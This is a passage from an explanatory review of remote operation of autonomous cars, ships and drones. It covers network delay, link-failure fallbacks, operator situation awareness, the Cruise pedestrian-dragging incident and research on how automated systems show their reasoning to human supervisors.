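Nuro's vague total is the only one of the typical figures that covers a round trip. Motional's two one-way figures add up to 380 milliseconds. Doubling a one-way figure gives only a rough estimate because, as Motional's figures show, video takes much longer to reach the operator than a short answer takes to return.

It is also unclear which steps these figures include. Waymo's letter defines latency as the time needed to send information between the agent and the car. If this excludes delays from the camera, compression and screen, the picture the agent sees is older than 150 milliseconds.

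Waymo told Markey that physical distance affects latency much less than the route through the network does, and that its American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that the extra 100 milliseconds for the centres in the Philippines undermines this claim. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal needs at least 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 kilometres from California to the Philippines. Distance therefore explains roughly half the difference, and the network presumably explains the rest.

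### How far a vehicle travels in the meantime

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres a second, or 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 250. If someone drove it remotely over such a link, the command would also have to travel back to the car, which would roughly double these distances to 4.2 and 6.9 metres. The table adds one second for the operator to react and shows how far the car travels before its brakes begin to work.

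| Speed | In 150 ms | In 250 ms | 300 ms round trip plus 1 s reaction | 500 ms round trip plus 1 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 2.1 m | 3.5 m | 18.1 m | 20.8 m |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 0.7 m | 1.1 m | 5.8 m | 6.7 m |
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.3 m |

A driver in the car with the same reaction time would cover 13.9 metres at 50 km/h. The link therefore adds about one car length in the first case and one and a half in the second.

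Tesla and Waymo use the two lower speeds as limits. According to Tesla's letter, its operators may drive a car directly as a last resort, starting when it is stationary or nearly so, and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of the lane of a fast road. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. At 10 mph the car could still travel more than its own length before braking, so Tesla's limit reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. At 2 mph the operator has to keep little more than a metre clear.

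### Experiments with delay and poor video

Kamtam and colleagues conclude that delays below 170 milliseconds have little effect on remote driving and that drivers can manage up to about 300. Beyond that, driving becomes difficult, and above 700 almost impossible. These boundaries are rough, partly because the underlying studies measured delay differently.

Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) tested short delays in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*. They had 29 students drive through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake. The delay between a command and the car's response, which represented the delay of the whole control loop, was 50 or 150 milliseconds. The longer delay made no significant difference to driving times, braking, steering or workload. There were no crashes at 50 milliseconds and three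 in each of the two rounds of drives at 150. These are too few to show that the delay caused them, but 150 milliseconds can't be called safe on this evidence either. Musicant and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on simulated highways, in which driving deteriorated significantly only at 250 milliseconds.

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, tested longer delays together with poor video. Their simulator already took 413 milliseconds to show a turn of the wheel on the screen. They added 100 or 300 milliseconds to this and compressed the video to 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second, compared with 9,000 in the best condition. The 25 participants made more steering corrections with the longer delay. The crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of about 30% to a more than sevenfold increase.

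With 300 milliseconds of added delay and the better of the two compressed videos, participants drove within 2 km/h of their speed in the best condition. With the same delay and the worst video, they drove more slowly and reported more mental effort. Poor video may also slow reactions directly. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues in which people took longer to respond when the picture was heavily degraded. Because the simulator was already slow to respond in its best condition, we can learn little from the driving experiment about how a fast link compares with a slow one.

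Performance deteriorated most sharply in an experiment with no human driver. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, ran 180 simulated drives at 30 km/h in which software steered a car from delayed video. The software completed every route with no added delay, 93% with 75 milliseconds added to the video, half with 150 milliseconds, and 37% with 225 milliseconds. Adding 100 milliseconds to the commands as well cut this to 10%. The system's own delay made the actual video delays about 62 milliseconds longer.

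In these failures, delay made the steering unstable. The software corrected for where the car had been, but the car had since moved, so the correction went too far. It then corrected the other way, again too late, and the car swung from side to side until it left the lane or crashed. Human drivers can fall into the same pattern, but they can also look ahead, slow down and wait for a correction to take effect, which probably explains much of the gap between these results and those of Musicant and colleagues. The collapse at 150 milliseconds is specific to this software and should not be read as a limit for people.

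People seem to adapt to delay even if nobody warns them about it. In *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), 18 people drove a real vehicle remotely around a track, through a slalom and into parking spaces, without knowing that the delay sometimes rose by 140 or 340 milliseconds. They changed their driving as much as participants in earlier experiments who knew about the delay. Those who noticed the change without being told seemed more frustrated, which is a good reason to show the current delay on the screen.

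Driving slowly reduces the effect of a delay but does not eliminate it. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which a vehicle changed lanes on a banked road at 1.2 metres a second, about walking pace. With a delay of 500 milliseconds and no compensation, its inner wheel ended up 15 centimetres over the lane border on average.

### Why advice can wait longer than steering

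Remote assistance tolerates more delay because the vehicle keeps driving itself while it waits. If a child runs into the road, the software has to brake whether or not the operator has seen the child. According to Waymo's letter, the average time between a car's request and the agent's answer is "a matter of seconds". Most of that must be the time the agent takes to look, think and respond, so another 100 milliseconds of network delay makes little difference. The car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Motional's cars usually ask for help when they are stationary or moving very slowly.

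A delay of seconds matters if the scene changes before the agent's answer arrives. Suppose a car requests help getting around a stopped lorry. The agent sees an empty lane and suggests a path through it, but by the time the answer arrives, a cyclist is about to enter the lane. Waymo describes an incident much like this, in which the car detected the cyclist and waited before taking the suggested path. Zoox likewise told Markey that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality due to the operator's out-of-date picture.

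This check protects against changes that the vehicle can detect and understand, but the vehicle often asks for help because it does not understand something. If it could not interpret a police officer's hand signals, it may not recognise that the officer has since signalled the opposite. Answers to questions like this should therefore expire after a short time. May Mobility reports that its system already prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands. The right time limit is an open question, and Markey's office found no research or federal standard on how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous.

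### When the link fails completely

A machine or a control centre usually detects a lost link by measuring the time since the last valid message. Khalil and Kwon's software, for instance, checked the age of the video frames and braked if it went too long without a usable one. The workstation needs a similar check, because a frozen picture of an empty road looks the same as a live one. The link can also fail in only one direction, so the operator may have good video but no control, or the vehicle may receive commands but be unable to send anything back.

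The next decision is how long the machine should wait before reacting. If it reacts to every short gap, it will keep abandoning its task. The bad spells in Minneapolis lasted long enough to trigger any timer set to a few seconds. If it waits too long, it may continue into danger. The right wait depends on whether a remote operator or the car itself is driving. A remotely driven car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second without commands, so it has to react in a fraction of a second. A car that drives itself and only needs an answer from the control centre can wait much longer. Waymo, Motional and Nuro told Markey what their cars do after losing the link, but not how long the cars wait first.

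**On the road**, autonomous vehicles usually pull over and stop as a fallback. Waymo's cars can drive on until they find a suitable place to stop, and Aurora's trucks can leave the freeway if nobody answers. If Motional's staff cannot solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone out to it.

Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a fast lane, in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps going, and it may block an ambulance. Markey's office points out that the plan assumes the car can reach a safe place without advice, although it may have asked for advice because it could not work out where to go. Waymo's 2 mph tool is for cars stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road, but it needs a working link, so it cannot help if the car is there because the link failed. The problem is harder with remote driving. If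 a person took over because the vehicle's software had failed, the same software may have to stop the vehicle when the link to that person drops.

A ship at sea needs a long distance to stop, and once stopped it drifts with the wind and current. It can anchor only in shallow enough water, and it needs suitable thrusters and power to hold its position. In open water, the safest choice may be to stay on the planned route at a lower speed and keep avoiding other vessels. In a narrow channel, doing the same could take the ship towards the shore or across the path of a ferry. The ship that Hoem and colleagues describe is under the closest human control in heavy traffic outside the harbour, where losing the link is most dangerous. Its fallback has to change along the route, and the operator has to know which one currently applies.

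A drone in level flight that loses its link can often continue for a while before starting its fallback flight plan. Turning for home after every brief interruption would repeatedly take it off the route that air traffic controllers expect.

The pilot and the controllers both need to know the plan before the link fails, because nobody can change it afterwards. Controllers have to keep other aircraft away from a drone that can no longer receive instructions, so they need to know when it will turn, where it will go and at what height. In American airspace, a drone can broadcast the transponder code 7400 to show that it has lost its link, but the code doesn't show where the drone is going. The pilot can phone the controllers with the plan, but only if the pilot knows which version is on board. The crew in Hobbs's account who never updated their plan would have given the controllers a route through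 terrain.

Restoring the link is also risky, because the operator's picture of the situation is out of date and the station may still be holding commands from before the failure. A pending command stopped the second Shadow's engine, so a station should discard such commands, or at least ask the operator to confirm them.

### What reduces the problem

**Using several networks** gives the machine another route when one is slow. Fezeu and colleagues conclude that combining phone companies' networks can shorten the worst delays but cannot fundamentally solve the problem. The companies may also share masts, cables or electricity, so their networks can fail together. A power cut, for example, can disable several networks and leave many vehicles needing help at once.

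**Lower speed** shortens the distance a machine covers during a delay and needs no prediction or extra equipment. But a car driving slowly on a fast road endangers the traffic behind it, a ship steers poorly at very low speed, and an aeroplane must fly fast enough to stay in the air.

**A prediction display** estimates where the vehicle is now and overlays this on the delayed picture. It can help a lot when the delay is long. Musicant and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Brudnak in which a 500-millisecond delay cut driving speed by 30% and made drivers stray about two and a half times as far from their path. Adding the display raised speed by 29% and reduced the deviation by 35%, compared with driving under the same delay without it. In Musicant and colleagues' own experiment, with a delay of 150 milliseconds, the display brought no measurable benefit, and participants braked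 harder in two of the traffic situations.

Their display assumed that the car would keep moving at its current speed, so it vanished whenever the car stopped and reappeared when the car pulled away, which may have startled participants into braking. A more fundamental weakness is that this kind of display predicts only the operator's own vehicle, so it cannot show a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the camera captured the frame.

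Thomas Porathe, who studies the design of ship controls at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, has proposed **running a copy of the ship's control system ashore** to predict the ship's decisions. If the copy receives the same data as the original, it should reach the same decisions, so the operator can see what the ship is probably doing even when the link is slow. If the link fails completely, the copy can keep estimating the ship's position and next manoeuvre.

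The copy becomes less accurate once the link fails, because it no longer receives the ship's readings of wind, current and other vessels. If its estimate of the current is wrong by half a knot, its estimate of the ship's position will be wrong by more than 900 metres after an hour. A single missing observation can cause a larger error. If the ship turns to avoid a fishing boat that the copy has no data on, the screen ashore will show the ship holding its course. Even with a working link, a lost message or a different software version could make the ship and the copy decide differently. The display should therefore mark the copy's output as an estimate, show the time since the last real data, and draw a growing area in which the ship might be.

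### Security of the link

Even a fast, reliable link can carry false information. To keep outsiders from sending commands, the vehicle and the centre should verify each other's identity, encrypt what they send, and reject recorded messages that someone sends again. In their letters to Markey, Waymo and May Mobility describe encrypted connections with verification in both directions, and both require operators to log in with more than a password. These measures do not protect against false position signals. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can make a car, ship or drone calculate the wrong position and send it to the centre over a secure link. The operator then sees that position on the map and has no reason to doubt it. The main defence is to compare the satellite position with independent evidence, such as radar, cameras, motion sensors or the depth of the water, and to alert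 the operator when they disagree.

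## What does an operator miss by watching through a screen?

Even a fast, reliable and secure link carries only what the machine's sensors record. People on board also feel the machine move, hear its engine and notice things at the edge of their vision. An operator in a control centre has only cameras and instruments, and may not realise that anything is missing, because the screen looks normal when no sensor detects a problem.

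### Which cues disappear

Linkov and Vanžura (2021) point out in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* that a remote driver cannot feel a car's speed, the slope of the road or the weight of the load, and cannot hear an engine that is starting to fail. Much of the feeling of speed comes from the roadside streaming past at the edges of the driver's view, which a narrow camera picture cuts off. A remote driver who doesn't keep checking the speedometer may therefore enter a bend too fast. A driver who cannot feel that the road runs downhill, or that the van is full, may brake at the usual point and stop too late. A flat picture also gives fewer clues to depth, so the driver can easily misjudge the gap between two parked cars. The driver also cannot see a cyclist in a blind spot between two cameras.

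On a ship, the crew judge the sea partly by how the hull rolls, pitches and slams into the waves. An operator in an office can't feel this motion and may hold a speed that is damaging the hull or the cargo. A rope caught in the propeller can make the ship shake, but the operator may not notice and leave the engine running. Navigators also watch the angle at which they see another vessel. If the angle stays the same while the vessel gets closer, the two are on course to collide. An operator who keeps switching between cameras can lose track of this angle and turn too late.

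Smell and sound matter most in the engine room. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) collected the views of 44 maritime professionals, 17 of them engineers or technical experts, and visited ferries and control centres, mainly in the Nordic countries. Engineers said they notice odd noises and smells, such as burning insulation, before a fault is bad enough to set off an alarm. An operator ashore would learn of the same fault only from the alarm. The study examined opinions and working conditions, and did not measure how much warning the engineers' senses give them.

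Drone pilots lose the same cues. The pilot whose throttle stuck could not feel the aircraft climbing. In rough air, a pilot on board feels the turbulence and slows down, while a remote pilot may keep flying at a speed that strains the wings. Landing by hand also depends on depth perception and peripheral vision, because pilots judge their height in the last few seconds partly by how the runway spreads out on both sides. With only a nose camera's narrow view, a remote pilot may level off too late and hit the runway hard, or too early and drop onto it.

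### Ship sense

Maritime researchers use the term "ship sense" for a navigator's gut feeling for how a ship will handle. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens to this sense when the navigator moves ashore. It builds on earlier work by J. Prison, who described good ship handling as "harmony" between the vessel and its surroundings. A ship handler achieves this harmony by drawing on the surroundings, the ship's inertia, its instruments, and personal spatial awareness, knowledge and experience.

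A handler on board sees the surroundings and feels the ship's inertia directly, as well as using the instruments. An operator ashore has only the instruments, and has to scan several screens to piece together a situation that someone on the bridge could take in by looking out of the window.

A captain's experience at sea may not transfer completely to the control centre. Captains who have learned to slow down when they feel the ship roll heavily must instead remember to look at a figure for the angle of roll.

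### The MUNIN trials

MUNIN was a European Union project on unmanned cargo ships for long ocean voyages. It built a prototype control centre in which each operator watched six simulated ships. Every ship had a dashboard with nine panels, and each panel had a flag that was green, yellow if something needed attention, or red if it needed action. An operator therefore had 54 flags to watch, along with a sea chart, a weather chart and a steering display.

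The project tested the prototype in two small trials. Man and colleagues report the first, and Man's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology* (2019), summarises both.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 master mariners and 1 ship engineer | 6 men |
| Scenarios | 2 engine faults, a collision risk, heavy weather, and a precise manoeuvre to meet a boarding crew | 4 collision risks, with side tasks |
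| Ships per operator | 6 | 6 |
| Time per participant | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| Evidence | Video, observers' notes, participants' spoken thoughts, interviews | Much the same, plus a questionnaire |

In the first trial, the mariners took turns as the operator and as the captain the operator could call in. One operator, busy with several tasks and concentrating on one part of the display, missed an alarm. Another participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". In some cases the system raised the alarm late or not at all.

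Operators who did notice an alarm often could not tell how urgent it was. Operators asked for cameras and microphones on the ships because they could not feel the waves or hear the engines. In the collision scenario, the operator expected to solve the problem alone and called the captain late. The captain then had to work out what was happening with no prior knowledge of the situation.

Man and colleagues partly blame the coloured flags. A flag shows that a value has crossed a limit, but not how quickly it is changing. An officer on the bridge often suspects trouble before an alarm sounds, but an operator ashore may have been looking at a different ship. Man and colleagues therefore recommend that alarms in a control centre show trends and give people more time to react than alarms on board do. However, earlier alarms usually mean more alarms, and operators can already have too many.

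For the second trial, the project built its software on top of a complete ship's bridge system. Operators located other traffic by radar and by the identity and position signals that ships broadcast. Researchers triggered alarms by hand at planned moments, and operators had to work out whether some of these alarms were false. Man reports that, even with familiar instruments, operators made decisions slowly, relied too much on the automation and lost ship sense. In their journal article on this trial, *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (2018), Man, Weber and colleagues call for designs that suit the operator's new surroundings rather than the old bridge.

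These trials can reveal problems, but they are weak evidence of how common those problems are. They involved at most 11 people, who had only a few hours to learn the system, and some of the software in the first trial was unfinished. Officers on real bridges also miss alarms, and neither trial ran the same scenarios with a comparison group on a ship's bridge, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) treats this comparison between remote operators and navigators on site as a key factor in how safe remote shipping is.

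### How researchers measure situation awareness

Such a comparison needs a measure of situation awareness beyond collision counts, because an operator can avoid a collision by luck, or understand the situation perfectly and still collide because there is no time left to act. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance.

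The best-established method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers stop a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask questions that have right and wrong answers. Seaways' *Bridging the gap* gives examples for a ship: where the nearby vessels are (perception), what the traffic means for the planned route (comprehension) and which conflicts could arise in the next 10 to 15 minutes (foresight). For remote driving, Linkov and Vanžura suggest asking about things the driver cannot feel, such as the slope of the road.

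Linkov and Vanžura cite an experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which experienced drivers gave more correct answers than novices after the screen went black. When the last image stayed on the screen, the difference disappeared, presumably because novices could look for the answers in the picture.

Researchers can't freeze traffic on a public road to question the operator. Asking questions during the drive takes the operator's attention away from driving. Researchers can use ratings and eye tracking instead, but the results do not always agree with those from the freeze method.

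In a self-rating, operators score their own awareness after the task. The second MUNIN trial used a self-rating questionnaire, adapted from one in which people score items such as the quality of the information and their own concentration from 1 to 7. Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task, but people cannot report what they failed to notice. According to Linkov and Vanžura, Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, found that self-ratings do not correlate with answers to freeze questions. Endsley concluded that they measure confidence. Operators with high confidence and low awareness are especially dangerous because they see no reason to check again or ask for help. Expert observers can do the rating instead, but they have to infer an operator's understanding from the operator's actions.

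An eye tracker continuously records where operators look and for how long, and it suits a fixed workstation. Linkov and Vanžura cite a study in which gaze predicted the answers to freeze questions, so the two measures can agree. However, an operator can look straight at a red flag without understanding it. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* adds that eye tracking has little research support as a measure of awareness and takes no account of what people hear. It would therefore be a poor way to test whether microphones in an engine room help.

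Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, compared 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. Most of the tools had limited evidence behind them. SAGAT had the most support, and they recommend it as the best current practice, though it is awkward to use. Some caution is warranted, partly because Endsley also wrote the review that Linkov and Vanžura cite to show that SAGAT's pauses do not disturb performance.

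The evidence also comes mostly from other kinds of work. Researchers had used 26 of the 38 tools with healthcare staff, and none of the 14 reviews dealt specifically with remote operation. If someone is watching six ships, it isn't obvious how to divide the questions between the ship with the problem and the other five.

### Do better displays help?

Sending more data to make up for missing cues can add work without improving understanding. The MUNIN operators had 54 flags, charts and instruments and still could not tell how urgent a problem was. Man and Persson visited a control centre with as many as 13 screens at one workstation, for systems that worked in different ways. Professionals in their study said constantly scanning many screens was tiring. Extra detail can also hold an operator's attention while something more important happens elsewhere on the display.

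**Wider video** helped operators in some experiments. Linkov and Vanžura cite research in which operators recognised objects from further away when they had more cameras, and another study in which extra views improved awareness. But every camera takes up network capacity, and in the Minneapolis tests more frames arrived late with three cameras than with one. Software can stitch several pictures into one panorama so that the operator doesn't have to switch between them. But because the cameras are in slightly different places, a nearby object at a join may appear twice or partly vanish.

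Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes how researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) developed a workstation called Prometheus in seven rounds, starting with a single screen in a van. The later version has directional sound, controls that give feedback through touch, and a panoramic display covering 225 degrees, about as much as a person can see without turning their head. The team tested it with a small autonomous ferry, using structured usability tests, biometric measurements and operators' comments.

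Ocean Autonomy Cluster reports that awareness improved substantially and mental load fell, so the study seems to have measured more than opinions. However, the article does not give any figures, state the number of participants or explain how the team measured awareness. The workstation also combined several changes, so an overall improvement would not show which of them helped.

Sound and vibration can replace some of what the operator would hear and feel on board. Linkov and Vanžura report that well-chosen warning sounds improve awareness and that motion feedback can help an operator sense how the vehicle is moving. But they also cite an experiment by Walker and colleagues that compared cars giving drivers more or less feedback and found no significant difference in awareness.

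A microphone in the engine room would be a cheap way to give the MUNIN operators what they asked for. It would work best for an operator watching one ship, since nobody can listen for a faint knock in six engines at once. With several ships, software would have to compare each engine's sound with its normal sound and alert the operator to a change. Smell is harder to replace, because a smoke or gas detector reacts only to certain substances, while an engineer can notice a smell without knowing what it is.

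**Augmented overlays** draw labels, outlines or predicted paths on top of the video. Linkov and Vanžura cite a study in which awareness improved when a display showed the positions and likely movements of objects near the vehicle. Moens and colleagues note that well-designed augmented reality can improve awareness, but that the technology can also harm it. An overlay marks only what the software has detected, so if every boat on the screen has a box around it except a kayak, the operator may well overlook the kayak. Musicant and colleagues found that their prediction display brought no benefit at a short delay.

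**Virtual-reality headsets** let an operator look around by turning their head, and can restore some depth by showing each eye a slightly different picture. This depth is useful mainly at short range, so it should help more with docking a ferry than with judging the course of a ship a mile away. The picture also has to follow the operator's head almost instantly. If a camera on the machine must turn first, the delay can make the operator feel sick. The machine can avoid this by constantly sending a view in every direction, but that needs much more data. A headset also hides the keyboard, the other screens and the operator's colleagues. It may suit someone driving one machine for a few minutes, but would be a poor choice for watching six ships through a whole shift.

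A map shows distances and routes well but leaves out anything the sensors have missed. Video can show what an object is but makes it hard to tell exactly where it is. Using both combines their strengths, but the operator has to match one to the other, which is difficult enough that researchers have used it as a test. Linkov and Vanžura describe an experiment in which people watched drone video and marked coloured targets on a map. The experiment measured awareness by the distance between the marks and the targets' real positions. Showing both views also gives the operator a way to catch a false satellite position, for example when the map puts a ferry in the middle of a river but the camera shows a quay right beside it.

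*Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026) applies this combination to planned ferries on the river in Gothenburg. One main screen gives an overview of the fleet, and the other shows the event the operator is handling. Five smaller screens each show the state of one ferry. Yang treats video as evidence to use alongside the map. The event determines which camera matters most, such as the cabin camera when a passenger needs help, or the cameras facing the dock and the sides during docking.

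Yang's evaluation gathered opinions and did not measure performance. Two people from the ferry project went through scenarios on the prototype and answered questions modelled on SAGAT. Yang did not score the answers, and left the screens visible, so the questions tested whether people could find information on the display rather than whether they had already taken it in. Yang therefore does not claim that the design improves awareness or safety.

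The review found that some text was too small and the meaning of the colours was not always clear. The display showed a delay of "28 ms", but a plain statement that the connection was strong would have meant more to the reviewers. Some information on the two main screens did not match, so in a real emergency the operator would have to work out which screen was right before deciding what to do about the ferry.

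## How can the operator tell what the machine knows and intends?

An operator watching clear, live video of a river may still not know what an autonomous ferry will do next. The video may show a kayak, but the ferry will avoid the kayak only if its software has detected it. The operator therefore needs to know what the machine has detected, what it plans to do and why, and its level of confidence. Transparency is the extent to which the machine shows this information.

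A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The software may detect the kayak but classify it as driftwood. It may classify the kayak correctly and still plan to pass on the side the paddler is heading for. Or it may assign only a 55% probability to the object being a kayak, while the screen shows the same solid outline as for a ship tracked for ten minutes.

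The operator also has to know whether the machine is steering itself. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the machine is in one mode and it is in another. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes two modes for autonomous ships, remote control and remote supervision, which correspond to remote driving and remote monitoring. If an operator thinks the ship is under supervision when it is under remote control, neither the operator nor the ship is steering to avoid a fishing boat ahead. The Hunter crew had this problem when they did not know that their autopilot was off.

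Supervision can mean that operators judge for themselves when to take over, or that they stay on standby until the system sends a request. Operators who expect a request may not be watching for problems.

A permanent, prominent label on the screen can prevent much of this confusion. Errors that a machine makes with high confidence are harder to deal with. The machine detects no problem, as with the hospital robots that drove into forklifts, so the control centre receives no warning.

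### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. The firm also could not interview some of the people who saw the most that night. The investigation is still unusually detailed about what the car's software inferred.

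A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car's software had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other vehicle that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. After the first impact, the software recognised and tracked the pedestrian only intermittently. Having detected that something occupied the road ahead, it began braking a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

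The software then inferred which part of the car had been in the collision from the pedestrian's tracked position just before impact. The laser scanners could pick up only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

Because of this mistake, the car tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying put. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then drove on with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

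The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and the software treated this as a fault in the car. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

The intermittent tracking was a sign that the pedestrian's position was uncertain, but the software discarded this uncertainty at the next step and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise acknowledged in a recall filing that the same fault could occur after other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

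Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again, so no display could have helped them stop it from setting off. According to notes from later interviews, one operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car pulling over. The rest of the company took much longer to learn what had happened.

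| Time | Information | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | Live video and sound | Remote assistance staff |
| 9:32 p.m. | A 14-second clip of the collision, without the dragging | Remote assistance staff, then managers |
| 9:49 p.m. | The label "minor collision" | Incident response team |
| After about 10:17 p.m. | Blood and skin on the road, two or three car lengths from the car | A contractor at the scene |
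| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video is ready | Nobody, because the system sent no alert |
| 2:23 a.m. | The contractor's photos | A database that staff began opening at 5:11 a.m. |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer's message that the car had moved after the impact | An online channel with 77 staff |
| 6:28 a.m. | A link to the full video | The same channel |

In the 14-second clip, the car appeared to hit the pedestrian and stop. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately". They were still giving reporters this statement the next day, after senior managers had learned that the car had dragged the pedestrian. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit, accusing the company of failing to disclose the car's second movement.

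The clip accurately showed the impact, which the car had registered, but left out the dragging, which the car had not recognised. A control centre that relies on a machine's own summary of an accident adopts the machine's errors. A clip that ran until the car had been stationary for a minute would have been far less misleading.

People also made errors. The remote assistance centre labelled the crash a "minor collision", and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, found no explanation for the label in the published reports. Koopman thinks the remote staff knew about the dragging almost at once. The interview notes support only the weaker claim that they saw the car move and heard bumps. They may not have realised that someone was underneath. Cruise does not seem to have asked them until 10 October. Koopman also argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote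 assistance before moving.

### Levels of transparency

A common scheme divides transparency into three levels, which correspond roughly to the three parts of situation awareness. At the first level, the machine shows what it perceives and what it is doing. The second level adds the machine's reasoning and the constraints it considered. The third adds a projection, which covers the expected outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in these estimates. Xu and colleagues, who studied people supervising several autonomous agents, describe the second and third levels this way.

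If a ship is about to meet a ferry, the first level marks the ferry on the chart. The second explains that the ship must give way because the ferry is approaching from its right. The third shows where both vessels will be in ten minutes, how close they will pass and how far off that estimate could be.

*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) uses four layers of information, derived from an analysis of the collision avoidance task: what the system has perceived, its reasoning, its decisions and its planned actions. Separating decisions from actions is useful because an operator can agree with one and reject the other. For example, an operator might agree that the ship should give way to a ferry but reject a planned turn towards shallow water.

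Another proposal is that a machine should be observable, predictable and directable, meaning that an operator can see what it is doing, foresee what it will do next, and change its course in time. Van de Merwe (2023) defines transparency as observability and predictability. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* that directability is also necessary, because overseeing a machine takes both knowledge of what it is doing and the power to intervene. A better display provides only the knowledge. An operator could not have redirected the Cruise car in the twentieth of a second before it set off again, however much information it had shown.

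Saghafian and colleagues also list questions a user should be able to ask a system: why it did one thing rather than another, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. They looked at 12 articles that mention oversight, so their paper is a better guide to how researchers use these terms than to whether the designs work.

### Experiments on ships

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues report the most informative maritime test of transparency in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The test used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

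More transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload, but navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic generally worsened results, but transparency cancelled out its effect on comprehension, so navigators understood the system's reasoning better even in heavy traffic. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about using the same approach where time is critical. The task was to interpret what the system displayed, so the results are better evidence of how well navigators understand the system than of how well they catch its mistakes.

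*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found a less consistent benefit. The study measured navigators' awareness with SAGAT, which uses unexpected questions. The navigators preferred the layers of information that helped them foresee what would happen next, but adding layers did not improve every part of their awareness. They also tended to make decisions passively, which is a serious drawback in someone whose job is to question the machine.

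In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that compare the system's plan with an alternative. Their planner adds up seven penalties for each possible manoeuvre, for things such as collision risk, breaking the collision rules and departing from the planned course or speed, and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the software finds which penalty the chosen manoeuvre reduces most compared with the alternative.

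Suppose a sharp turn scores 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the planned course, while a slight turn scores 6 and 1, and lower scores are better. The system chooses the sharp turn because its total is 5 rather than 7. Its biggest advantage is in collision risk, so the screen explains the choice by showing how much further apart the ships will pass. The screen leaves out that the sharp turn takes the ship further off its planned course.

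Four experienced officers watched videos of four encounters with these explanations on the screen, and accepted or declined each plan. All four accepted the plans for the two encounters with a single vessel. Three declined the plan for an encounter with two oncoming vessels because they wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the collision rules. They could understand the plan and still reject it for a reason the planner did not account for.

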